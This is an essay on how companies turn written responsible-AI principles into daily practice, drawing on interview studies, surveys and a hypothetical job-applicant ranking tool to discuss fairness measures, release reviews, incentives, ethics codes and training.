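# How ethical commitments are kept active in the daily work of building and using AI

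## What written principles leave to daily practice

Responsible AI is the technology industry's name for work on the fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability of AI systems. Its best-known products are written principles, which are published statements of the values a company means to follow or of how it intends a model to behave. Some fill half a page with commitments to fairness and human dignity. Others, like OpenAI's Model Spec for how its models should behave, are much longer. By 2019 at least 84 initiatives around the world had issued AI principles (Mittelstadt, 2019, *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*), and they largely agreed with one another. The European Commission's expert group, for instance, chose respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

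A written principle has to be built into a product, then reconsidered when the product changes. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed fourteen people who design or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. One described a chatbot that gives information to people who may be living under exploitation. Its designers assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, collects no IP addresses, resets a session after two hours of inactivity and has a quick-exit button. Even with these thorough safeguards, the organisation faced new decisions when it considered a feature that would pass users on to human advocates. The feature raised questions about consent and about who would receive sensitive information. Someone had to notice that it affected the value behind the original design, and have the time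 and authority to delay it.

"Daily practice" here means this continuing work, and most of the research on responsible AI in companies is about it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, places responsible AI in everyday decisions and trade-offs.

### "Be fair" in a tool that ranks job applicants

In a hypothetical example, a company (the developer) builds software that ranks job applicants, and employers (the deployers) buy and use it. The developer's published principles include the words "be fair".

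Before anyone writes code, the team must first choose a target that it can measure, because software cannot rank people by how "good" they are. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) discusses a similar case, in which an employer wants personable sales staff, finds "personable" hard to define, and settles for applicants with the highest predicted sales. That choice can decide who gets hired, because high sales may be more common in one group than another, or the software may predict them less accurately for some groups. The records themselves may also be wrong. Suppose the employer used to give women the quieter sales districts. Past sales then understate what women can sell, and software trained on those records will repeat the error. The data that the team holds back for testing contain the same error, so the tool will look accurate.

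A principle such as "be fair" does not tell a team how to define the problem it is trying to solve, and teams may settle that definition without debating the ethics. In six months of fieldwork with one corporate data science team, Passi and Barocas found that the definition of the problem in a car-lending project changed with negotiation and the available data, and that staff rarely worked it out with ethics explicitly in mind. A study of one team is thin evidence about the industry.

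When the team later tests the ranking for bias, it has to measure fairness numerically, and the difficulty is partly mathematical. The philosopher Björn Lundgren (2023), in *In defense of ethical guidelines*, points out that when a quality is more common in one group than in another, and nobody can predict it perfectly, some sensible measures of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. Suppose a hundred people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in the first and 20 in the second would do the job well. The tool shortlists 50 people from the first group, 40 of them suitable, and 20 from the second, 16 of them suitable. By two measures it treats the groups alike, since it finds 80% of the suitable people in each, and 80% of each shortlist is suitable. But it also shortlists 10 of the 50 unsuitable people in the first group (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%), so an unsuitable applicant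 from the first group is four times as likely to get an interview. The team could equalize those rates by shortlisting 16 unsuitable people from the second group, but then only half of that group's shortlist would be suitable, and recruiters might learn to distrust it.

Lundgren still defends using a word as vague as "fairness". He argues that it covers a value no single measure captures, and that guideline writers can require developers to choose a measure, act on it and disclose it. That seems right, though it leaves the difficult choice to the developers.

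Written principles also leave open how large a gap between groups should stop a release until someone resolves it, and how large a gap can be noted for the next version. After the sale, an employer may tell recruiters to read only the top twenty names, so everyone ranked lower is rejected. The developer may consider that the employer's responsibility. One technology developer told Do-Ngoc and Carmel that the ethics of a technology are the responsibility of whoever applies it, because its creator cannot know the uses in advance. But the employer did not choose the sales target or the fairness measure, and may never hear of either. A year later, the developer runs an A/B test, which gives two versions of the product to different users and compares how they respond. Recruiters fill posts faster with the new version, but nobody has planned to count which applicants it pushed down the list.

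For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 people in product-management roles, the jobs that set a product's priorities and coordinate its team. About 77% named a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like as a challenge in using generative AI responsibly, far more than named any other challenge on the list.

### Reviews, team norms, training and incentives

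In a release review, a model, product or feature must pass a check by someone outside the team before release. The reviewer may be an ethics worker (an employee whose job is to find and reduce ethical problems in other teams' products) or an outside assessor, whom the developer does not employ. Often the team must first write an impact assessment, a structured account of whom the system could harm, how, and what the team will do about it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) describes a version in which internal auditors look, before deployment, for ways the system could fail to meet the company's declared principles. For the ranking tool, an auditor would ask why the team chose sales as the target and request error rates by group. The review changes the outcome if it identifies a problem the team missed or if the reviewer can refuse to approve the release.

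Team norms determine whether a doubt reaches a reviewer. An engineer on the ranking tool may suspect a problem with the sales records but keep quiet because colleagues treat the target as settled or leave such questions to the legal department. *Power and Play* (2024), a study of how teams discuss AI ethics, uses the phrase "license to critique" for a team member's sense of which ethical criticisms they may raise at work. The study also warns that a checklist can narrow a review to the issues on the list. A team that has ticked "tested for gender bias" may feel it has dealt with fairness and never discuss the quiet sales districts.

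Training acts even earlier, by influencing what people notice. Do-Ngoc and Carmel divide the route from concern to product into four steps: someone perceives a problem, judges how much it matters, acts on it, and gets the result into the system or its rules. A concern can fail at the first step. When they asked one participant, who works on data-driven trafficking investigations, whether demographic indicators could lead to profiling by nationality or race, the participant had almost nothing to add. In another project, a concern made it through all four steps. A team building a screening tool for workers considered collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff were in favour, but the developers weighed the benefit against the risk to the workers and left photographs out.

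In a study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, employees were asked about their companies' AI principles. They resisted the idea of compulsory training, but took the existence of training as a sign that the principles were important. Cancelling a course may therefore suggest to employees that the principles have become less important.

Incentives are what people gain or lose by acting on a concern: bonuses, promotions, deadlines, the regard of a manager. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions and rewards at work were "very tied to shipping stuff". The survey points the same way, at least for expensive measures. Respondents who reported clear incentives for responsible use were more likely to report audits and bias tests, while for privacy precautions and transparency measures the researchers found no statistically significant link. A product manager can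 read a supplier's terms of service on her own initiative. She cannot commission an audit that way. (These are people's own reports at one point in time, so the survey cannot show that the incentives caused the audits.)

### Who pays for a delay, and who pays for the harm

A calculation with invented figures shows how strongly incentives can influence a decision. The team behind the ranking tool suspects a bias. Finding and removing it would delay the launch, and the team would lose 20 units through missed targets and smaller bonuses. Launching now carries a 10% chance of harm worth 1,000 units. The team would bear only 5% of that harm, and the remainder would fall on rejected applicants, customers and others in the company.

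The team's expected loss from launching is therefore 0.10 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 5 units. It would lose 20 units by waiting, so it launches. The expected harm to everyone is 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 units, five times the loss from waiting. This can happen even if nobody on the team is wicked or careless. Smith and colleagues use the economists' term "moral hazard" for situations like this, in which people neglect a risk because it seems to be someone else's to handle or because their role gives them no reason to attend to it.

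The company can change the result by giving a reviewer the power to block the launch and the duty to count all the harm, or by changing what the team stands to lose.

| Who decides, and on what terms | Cost of delay to them | Expected loss they count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team, bearing 5% of the harm | 20 | 5 | Launch |
| Reviewer who can block and counts all the harm | 20 | 100 | Delay |
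| Team, with a bonus that makes it bear 25% of the harm | 20 | 25 | Delay |
| Team, bearing 5%, with its bonus mostly protected if it delays for an ethical reason | 4 | 5 | Delay |

The table omits a reviewer who can only advise because advice doesn't change the team's sum. If the reviewer's own bonus depends on launches, the second row starts to resemble the first.

The example also suggests why better information can fail to change a team's decision. A reviewer who counts all the harm should wait once its probability passes 2%, because 2% of 1,000 is 20. The team, on its original terms, should wait only once the probability passes 40%. If a training course or a better bias test raises everyone's estimate from 1% to 10%, the reviewer will now decide to wait, but the team will still go ahead.

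Real teams are less driven by reward than this one. About 80% of the people in the survey by Smith and colleagues said they had taken at least one responsible-AI step, many of them presumably without a reward for it. But real teams, unlike this one, can only guess at the probability of harm. They know to the week how long a delay would last, while anyone in a hurry can dispute the guess about harm, which probably makes them even more likely to launch.

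### Mittelstadt's argument and the reply to it

Mittelstadt, an Oxford researcher, based his 2019 paper on a comparison with medicine. AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, and people found this reassuring because the medical principles have had real influence. Mittelstadt argued that this influence came from the conditions surrounding the principles, and that AI development lacks those conditions in four respects.

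Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the patient's interest. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and their companies' principal duties run to shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history, in which scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to specific rules, whereas AI developers come from many disciplines and have no settled account of what a good developer does. Hospitals use ethics committees, review boards and precedents to apply principles to particular cases. Comparable techniques for AI had mostly stayed in universities, and they cost money that companies may prefer to save. The two fields also differ in accountability, since a negligent doctor can lose her licence, while a software engineer expelled from a professional body can go on working.

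Mittelstadt therefore gave little weight to agreement on the word "fair". People with quite different views of fairness can endorse the same sentence, and their disagreement emerges only when someone has to build the system. He cited a meta-analysis of research on professional codes in general, which found that codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations embedded them in their culture and enforced them. Without that, principles can serve as what critics call ethics washing, in which organisations adopt ethical language or procedures for the sake of reputation without changing their decisions. His remedies included binding accountability structures, licences for developers of high-risk systems, and a shift of attention from the ethics of individual professionals to that of their employers. Part of his case is now dated because, as Smith and colleagues note,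 regulation of AI is growing, though it is still limited.

The usual reply is that principles give objectors something to appeal to. An engineer who thinks the ranking tool is unfair can say that it breaks the company's public promise, which is a stronger position than private unease. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) says that employees can threaten to leave or turn to activism if the company violates its principles, and that civil society can hold the company to principles that are public. Product managers told Smith and colleagues that principles help them bring other priorities into a discussion about speed. In the survey, respondents whose organisations had responsible-AI principles were more likely to report each of the eight practices the researchers examined. Mittelstadt co-authored that study, and its figures do not refute his argument, since a company that publishes principles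 may well start training courses and audits at the same time, and the interviewees thought principles insufficient without committed leaders or resources.

The reply is sound as far as it goes, and Mittelstadt had allowed for some of it. He saw cause for hope in staff protests, and added that acting on conscience often comes at a high personal cost. An appeal also needs somebody with the power to grant it. So whether a principle matters in a given company is mostly a question of fact about that company, and four questions get at it:

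- Who could stop or change the work? For the ranking tool this might be the product manager, a reviewer, an executive, the employer who bought it, or no one in particular.
- What information reached them? A reviewer who saw only an overall accuracy score could not have known about the sales districts.
- What would stopping have cost them? The cost may be a bonus, a promotion, a customer or a job, and it may fall on a different person from the one who would suffer the harm.
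- What changed in the thing the developer built or the deployer used? A new target, a delayed launch, a missing photograph field and a withdrawn product all count. A meeting at which everyone agreed that fairness is important does not.

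## What practitioners say about ethics in their daily work

Few researchers get to observe how a company answers these questions, so most ask the people who work there. The broadest summary of the replies is a review of 161 studies by Deng and colleagues, which appeared in August 2026. They started from 45 papers they already knew, searched computer-science databases and several broader ones, and followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers. The search ended in August 2025. To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed and contain evidence from people who work on AI in industry, which ruled out tests of new fairness tools that involved no practitioners. All nine reviewers had written papers that qualified, and five work at Microsoft Research, so this is a survey of the field by insiders.

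Researchers conducted interviews in 106 of the studies (with an average of 27 participants), surveys in 28, and workshops in 26. Only two studies included a controlled experiment, in which researchers change one thing for some people but not others and compare the results. The studies therefore provide plenty of evidence about what practitioners think is happening, but very little about what would have happened to a product if the company had acted differently.

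The evidence is also mostly Western. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia. Deng and colleagues give the share that included Americans as about 80% in one passage and 38.42% in another, so neither figure is reliable. The lower one probably counts authors instead of participants by mistake. Authors based in the United States contributed to 73 of the papers, and 73 is 38.42% of 190, which could be the total if a paper counts once for each country its authors work in.

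Thin coverage matters because people in different places may mean different things by an ethical problem. Di (2023) compared technology workers in China and the United States and found that the Americans worried about big data reinforcing racial and gender inequality, while the Chinese workers were more hopeful that it would narrow income differences between regions. Deng and colleagues treat this as a sign of low awareness of responsible AI in China, but it could equally show that the Chinese workers were aware of a different problem.

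The evidence is also weak on generative AI, because most of the studies concern older systems that predict or classify. Deng and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the places researchers still need to study.

### What has improved, and what has not

In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never thought of fairness or explainability as part of their job, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In later studies, far more people can say why these things matter. The best evidence for a real change comes from Vaast (2025), who returned in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020. They thought people around them now took AI ethics more seriously. Most other comparisons are between different samples taken a few years apart, which is weaker evidence of change.

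The work has also become more of a job. In the early studies, developers found biases by accident or began an informal test after a chat at the water cooler, and some had instructions to deal with public calamities and leave it at that. Since 2023 researchers have met responsible-AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts, and teams that run fairness tests as a matter of routine. Several recent studies even found companies that had put good documentation into some people's performance targets. That last change is small but interesting, because it gives the person who writes the documentation something to lose by skipping it. (It doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the result, and practitioners do worry that documentation is turning into paperwork.)

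More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The complaint appears throughout, from the earliest papers to the latest. This is a count of papers, not companies, and people who do this work have an obvious reason to think it deserves more money. Still, the details are consistent. Teams are short of staff, companies assign engineers to the core model first, and bias testing has to fit a timetable the product team has already set. The problem is worse at start-ups than at large companies, since many start-ups are trying to stay in business through the year.

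Deng and colleagues also count more than 120 papers in which practitioners lack the expertise to do the work well. In one of the studies, people who wanted to remove a bias deleted the column for each person's sex. That would fail in the job-ranking tool, because the quiet sales districts would still reveal which people were women. In another, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what they meant, then used the ones they had picked to argue that the model was fair. Since some measures conflict, a team that tries enough of them has a good chance of finding one that its model passes.

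Practitioners can become more aware of ethical issues and still give them the same low priority, because an engineer who cares about fairness may also have a launch deadline to meet.

### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Three interview studies show in more detail how a concern can go unaddressed even when nobody opposes it. The earliest, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), draws on interviews with 26 people in 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and eleven did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Volunteers had trouble explaining the work in their performance reviews. In several cases a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go live.

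Rakova and colleagues sorted what they heard into practices that were common, practices that a few organisations had begun to adopt, and hopes:

| Question for the company | Common in 2019 | Beginning to appear | What interviewees hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it act? | After bad press or pressure from regulators | Before release, through its own reviews | Early enough to anticipate risks |
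| How does it measure success? | By revenue, clicks and user numbers | With company-wide measures for responsible-AI projects | By effects on society as well |
| Who is accountable? | Often nobody in particular | Several teams, through additions to existing processes | Every part of the business that works on a product |
| How does it settle conflicts between goals? | Staff rely on their own values and contacts | Rigid incentives discourage staff from tackling them | By its stated mission and values |

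The bottom row shows that a new practice can make things worse. Some organisations had formal incentives by then, but these were so rigid that they discouraged people from dealing with ethical conflicts at all.

Rakova and colleagues then took their early findings to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. Several groups there recommended that employees, internal committees, investors and board members all be able to stop an AI system, with nobody able to overrule them. The audience was self-selected and interested in responsible AI, and it is hard to imagine a company giving so many people an absolute veto. But the groups had noticed that the right answer may be to build no AI system at all, a possibility that a fairness test leaves out.

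For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics workers, and many people on them said they would be glad to help, but the ethics workers lacked authority. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win each change by persuasion, looking for allies and working out whose opinion counted in a given team. Sociologists call the wider pattern "decoupling", in which an organisation adopts a policy to satisfy outsiders while its main work carries on much as before. Decoupling is less sinister than ethics washing, since everyone involved can be sincere.

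Launch dates were a major obstacle to ethics work. Product managers controlled the time and the money, and they resisted advice that would delay a release. One former employee of a large company recalled teams saying they had no time because they had to get to launch. Teams also tended to call in ethics workers after training the model, when switching to a new dataset or a different target would mean missing the launch date. Interviewees who had joined at the design stage reported better experiences, because their suggestions could still shape the product without much rework.

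The demand for numbers was another obstacle. Many teams work towards a "North Star" metric, a headline figure such as revenue or monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that it would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by adding some friction to make it safer. He did not think he ever saw concrete enough evidence. The company's existing figures would show any engagement lost to friction, but the harm was a prediction, so the product stayed the same unless somebody could prove that prediction. Engineers also wanted numbers for fairness. When one interviewee showed them a fairness toolkit, they asked whether the threshold was 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer.

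Frequent reorganisations made all this harder. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier teams had tried. Reorganisations were especially disruptive for ethics workers, whose influence often came only from personal relationships.

Individuals bore the risk of speaking up. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he could see himself finding a serious problem just before a launch and having to blow the whistle with no protection. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were also more likely to feel they had to speak up. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines.

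People on the other side of these negotiations may hardly have noticed them. A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and such issues rarely came up. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. This informal poll proves little, but one would expect more of the managers to know of such teams if they were central to product decisions.

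By 2023 some companies had gone much further. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people at eight technology companies between February and July 2023. Some of the companies had release reviews with several checkpoints, and some had built fairness measures into the platform engineers use to run A/B tests, so that a team could see how a change affected both fairness and the business in one place. These tools made it much easier to find a problem, but getting someone to fix it was still difficult, since a product team gives up almost nothing to measure a problem but may have to give up a feature to fix it.

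One applied scientist joined a major launch three months before the product was due to ship and was told on arrival, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure. During the release of a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs, but the product team considered that capability a selling point. They compromised, with the product team keeping the capability and accepting the cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

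Release reviews did help by strengthening the position of ethics workers, and at some companies a team had to make the essential changes before it could release. Several interviewees were content to supply information and leave the decision to others. The applied scientist who had three months ultimately thought product managers should decide, because a model also has to be useful to people and affordable to run. That is a fair reason, but product managers' own targets usually favor usefulness and affordability over ethical concerns.

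### The business case and where it runs out

Practitioners who cannot order a change have to persuade others to make it, usually by showing that it is good for the company. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers, and instead offered to help them make a better product. Interviewees in the 2019 study argued that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it afterward. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics workers made three kinds of pitch, based on the law, product quality and public crises.

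The law was the most effective source of pressure on companies. One interviewee explained that if a single lawyer says regulation requires something, that overrides any amount of disagreement among executives. Some companies had whole teams working on model documentation or on fairness in advertising because legislation existed or was coming. Deng and colleagues also report that the mere prospect of regulation leads companies to hire people and write internal rules.

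Presenting an ethical concern as a product quality problem works when the harm would also hurt the business. A manager at a social media company could argue that racial bias in how creators earn money would damage trust in the platform and slow its growth. Customer demand can strengthen the argument. Deng and colleagues describe teams whose work on explaining their models gained support once buyers made clear that they wanted it.

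A crisis, such as an election, a period of unrest or a bad news story, temporarily gives ethics teams unusual freedom, and the results sometimes last. For example, one engineer's emergency measure for distinguishing types of sensitive content grew into a broader project.

Making a business case helps get ethics work done, and an ethics worker with no authority would be foolish not to use it. But it also determines which ethics work gets done. Ahlawat and colleagues named their paper after the "minimum viable product", a first version with just enough in it to release, because they thought the ethics that survived negotiation was similarly pared down. A manager who works on fairness told them there is "virtually no way" to get the work done when there is no legal risk in the near or medium term and fairness would noticeably hurt the product's results.

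Small groups do badly under this arrangement. An engineer wanted to promote local community content that would help people take part in civic life, but the product team objected that so little content would not help it meet its main targets. The ranking tool would have the same problem, because its buyers are employers rather than rejected applicants. Its developers might well persuade employers that a biased ranking costs them money by overlooking good saleswomen. But that argument is much weaker for a minority so small that its members barely affect total sales, however badly the tool treats them.

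The business case can also lead companies to choose the wrong remedy. A company can lower its risk by blocking every output that contains certain words for identity groups, but this removes the people in those groups from the product. At one platform, executives wanted to reduce all civic and political content to keep users entertained, until a team responsible for information integrity pointed out that some of it was valuable.

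Do-Ngoc and Carmel heard a similar worry about software that rates companies' supply chains for the risk of forced labour. The buyer wants to lower its own exposure, and the easiest way may be to drop a risky supplier. One adviser to civil society groups doubted that this does much for the workers left behind. The adviser pictured corporate risk and worker risk as two circles that only partly overlap, which is a good description of the business case in general.

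Legal arguments are weaker where a law is vague, because the company's own staff decide first what complying with it means. Both Deng and colleagues and Ahlawat and colleagues cite research on American anti-discrimination and privacy law in which companies created offices and procedures, and courts came to accept the procedures as evidence of compliance even where conduct had not changed. Some ethics workers also found that compliance crowded out the rest of their job. One had worked on making systems understandable to users until the team switched to legal requirements. This worker felt that the team was now doing right by the company and the regulator but had lost sight of the people who use the products.

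### What interviews can show about products

Interviews are good evidence of how the people involved experienced a decision, including who had to agree, which arguments worked, and why somebody kept quiet. Company records rarely contain this. When people at different firms, in different years, tell separate researchers that launch dates take priority over ethical concerns, it is reasonable to believe this is common.

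Practitioners' accounts are much weaker evidence of what happened to the product than of their own work. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed could explain in detail how they found and measured problems, but admitted they knew little about what the product team did with the findings. Even honest practitioners can't report on decisions they didn't witness. And if a bias disappeared after a practitioner warned about it, the team might have removed it without the warning.

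The results also depend on who agrees to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements or on the advice of company lawyers, and four of those who accepted did not want to be recorded. It is unclear which way this biases the results. People with the worst stories may have the strictest agreements, but people whose warnings led to a quiet fix may also decline because they see nothing worth discussing.

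Self-reported numbers need the same care. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. An auditor who made fifty recommendations and saw forty-nine of them adopted would be counted in that 80%, so the figure doesn't show that companies ignore most audits.

The most useful interviews produce claims that someone else could check, such as that the anti-trafficking chatbot resets itself, rather than that a product team "took ethics seriously." To find out whether a reviewer improved the ranking tool, a researcher would want the error rates before and after the review, the date of each change, and ideally the same figures from similar teams that had no reviewer. Hardly any of the 161 studies provide anything close to this data.

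### Is there a "gap" between principle and practice?

Most of this research assumes that a company has principles, that its practice falls short of them, and that the task is to close the gap with training, better tools or more authority for the people who object. Do-Ngoc and Carmel, whose study of anti-trafficking systems appeared in November 2026, think this is misleading because people work out what a principle means while they are building something, so there is no finished principle for practice to fall short of. They also argue that many ethically important choices, such as which data can stand for "exploitation", look technical to the people making them.

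Do-Ngoc and Carmel's argument is somewhat stronger because they studied anti-trafficking work, where money is a less obvious explanation for ethical failures than it is when an advertising company neglects fairness. Most of the people they interviewed seem to care a great deal about protecting victims, yet they disagreed sharply about what that required. The chatbot's designer wants to leave no trace that an abuser could follow, while an investigator who works with dark-web intelligence wants every trace available, because a trace could lead to a victim. The investigator was prepared to use such data "regardless of any repercussions". Both could sign a statement that says "respect privacy" and still treat data this differently.

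Do-Ngoc and Carmel attribute this to the institutions and professions people come from. Investigators learn to fear failing to find a victim, while people who run support services learn to fear exposing one. As a result, each group notices some ethical problems easily and others hardly at all.

The study's four steps from concern to product, called the moments of perception, judgement, situated action and socio-technical materialisation, help to show where a concern gets lost. One participant was developing a prototype to estimate the risk of forced labour at sea from vessel and administrative data. The participant noticed that treating people as data strips away much of their context and may take away their say in what happens to them (perception), and concluded that building the tool responsibly would require long engagement with the people who would use it or be affected by it (judgement).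 But the work was done on a fellowship that came with no resources, contacts or mandate for such engagement (action). The participant lost motivation and left the prototype unfinished (materialisation).

The team that left photographs out of its screening tool had more favourable circumstances. One of its researchers credited the "luxury of time" that comes with working in a research institute, and the team had met the workers who would use the tool. When the project later had to change institutions, a partner organisation took it on.

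The story of the unfinished prototype fits the usual account of a gap, since somebody knew what to do but lacked the means. The new claim concerns the first moment, when nobody sees a problem, and the evidence for it is thin. It relies on cases like the investigator who had almost nothing to add when asked about profiling by nationality. That response might reflect a blind spot that comes with the profession, caution, or tiredness at the end of a long interview. Another participant who built tools for police and border agencies did worry about biased data and surveillance. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that an academic background helped, which is plausible, but 14 interviews cannot separate the effects of a profession from differences in who chooses it.

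Even so, the distinction matters in practice, because a company that misjudges where its concerns get lost will choose the wrong remedy. Giving the investigator the power to halt a project would achieve nothing if he or she never sees profiling as a reason to use it. Someone from a community that police often profile might raise the issue in the first meeting. The developer of the forced-labour tool had already seen the problem and needed a budget to address it.

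## Codes, courses and team exercises: do they change what engineers do?

One inexpensive way to help people who miss ethical problems is to give them a code of ethics to read. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, has had a code since 1972 and intends it as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether reading the code changes what people say they would do.

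The participants were 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. They imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer, then responded to 11 short dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". Most of the dilemmas came from posts on a programmers' question-and-answer site. In one, participants chose between copying work data onto a personal drive to continue at home and staying late at the office. Another resembled "Dieselgate", the scandal in which Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and lowered a car's pollution only during them.

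The researchers told a random half of the participants that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. The researchers could see which students had opened the full code. Excluding the two who had barely looked at the material did not change the result.

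This makes a large effect unlikely, but a moderate one could have gone unnoticed. Only 49 of the professionals saw the code and 56 did not. On a dilemma that splits people evenly, groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 27 percentage points or more, and testing 11 dilemmas at once raises that threshold. On the dilemma about collecting user data, 28% of the students who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 44% of those who did not. This difference could be real or due to chance. The comparison group had also just heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a code with a vaguer reminder.

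Having people read a code once can show whether the text alone changes the stated intentions of somebody with nothing at stake, but not what happens when a company enforces a code for years or when an engineer who already objects to something quotes the code to her manager. Experiments in other fields don't settle the question either. McNamara and colleagues cite several in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and others that found no effect.

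The answers also show how little a general belief in ethics can predict. Of the 105 professionals, 100 thought ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation, yet 42 said they would build the software that cheats the test. (The published table calls the options only A and B, but the students' answers show which is which. Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen story and none of them would build the software, while 47 of the 63 chose B, so B has to be the refusal.)

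Of the 44 students who did not mention Volkswagen, 12 would have built it. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known scandals might influence developers more than a code of ethics does. But the researchers did not decide at random who knew the story, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. The dilemma also resembled the scandal so closely that anyone who recognised it knew how the real case had ended.

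### Courses and workplace training

A course has far more time to influence people than a questionnaire does. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme brings philosophers into ordinary computer science courses, so students consider ethical questions alongside the technical material that raises them. This seems a sensible response to the problem, described in the previous section, that many ethically important choices look purely technical to the people making them.

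It is much harder to find out whether such teaching changes conduct. A survey at the end of a course can show that students are more interested in ethics or more confident about discussing it, and a marked assignment can show that they are better at spotting problems. Studying conduct would mean following graduates into jobs with launch dates and bonuses, and comparing them with similar graduates who had not taken the course. Medical and nursing educators have more experience with this kind of teaching. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of health education in which courses built on unsettling cases and guided reflection improved ethical reasoning and readiness for difficult situations, though people can have these abilities without using them.

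Nahar and colleagues also saw workplace training fall short. During 2023 they spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible-AI (RAI) practices. Its governance team had prepared templates, step-by-step instructions and training materials, and it coached the data scientists individually. Most of the data scientists still did the minimum. One skipped the parts of a design template on fairness and validation and filled in only what helped with her immediate task. One team completed its assessment after the fact to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately said the project had none.

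The study covered a single organisation and had no comparison group, so the training may have had some effect that the researchers could not detect. But the organisation did not have the shortage of training or guidance that people usually complain about, and its data scientists still treated responsible AI as less urgent than their clients' deadlines.

### Values levers

Some ordinary parts of the job may do more than a course to change what engineers do. *Building Values into the Design of Pervasive Mobile Technologies* (Shilton, 2011) reports on two years of observation in a Los Angeles university laboratory that built phone software to record people's movements and habits. The laboratory had hired Shilton to work on privacy, so she was an advocate as well as an observer. The students were under pressure to publish, and they thought mostly about the systems they were building and hardly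 at all about the personal data passing through them. When Shilton asked one student who was responsible for a project's data, the student asked why that mattered.

Shilton noticed that some routine activities nevertheless got people talking about privacy and consent. She called them "values levers" because they pried open conversations about values in the middle of other work. One was testing new software on yourself, a common practice. A graduate student working with location data put a map of her recent journeys into a presentation. Her colleagues saw from the erratic line that she had been cutting through car parks and petrol stations to avoid rush-hour traffic. She took the map down immediately, and they teased her about her driving for weeks. On another occasion, a colleague who could see her data teased her for not leaving the house all weekend. She later said this was partly why she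 became interested in privacy.

She later led the development of the laboratory's Personal Data Vault, a store that lets people control their own data and decide what to share with an application.

Working with statisticians had a similar effect. They came to the weekly design meetings and kept asking what the data could support, which led to questions about how to present, share and protect it. In the job-ranking example, a statistician at the first meeting might well have asked how the employer assigned its sales districts.

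The laboratory's formal ethics review did much less to change how students thought. *Technology Development with an Agenda* (Shilton, 2010) reports that students saw the university's review board as a hurdle and often left the forms to an administrator. One student lost all respect for the board when it approved what the student considered the most invasive project possible, and objected only that some forms were not in a locked cabinet. The student's colleagues, who understood the systems very well, had no power to stop a project. That power belonged to the board, which, at least in this student's view, did not understand the systems.

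Values levers have limits too. A staff member who was shocked to see her home and workplace on a map grew used to sharing her location, and later told Shilton that it was "no big deal". The laboratory had changed its students' interests and produced a new privacy tool, the Personal Data Vault. A health application, meant to ask people about matters such as sleep and food, was supposed to use the vault. But the team ran short of time before the first rollout, so it left the vault out of the first prototype and put off full authentication and security until the second.

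The setting was also unusually favourable. The laboratory's leaders cared about privacy, a grant paid for Shilton's work, and she was evaluating work she had taken part in. Still, a company could use the method at almost no cost. For example, the developers of the ranking tool could run their own old job applications through it and see who gets rejected.

### A fairness checklist

Self-testing works best when the developers resemble the people the product might harm. If nobody on the ranking team ever had a quiet sales district, testing with their own applications will not reveal that problem. A checklist can make sure somebody asks about it anyway.

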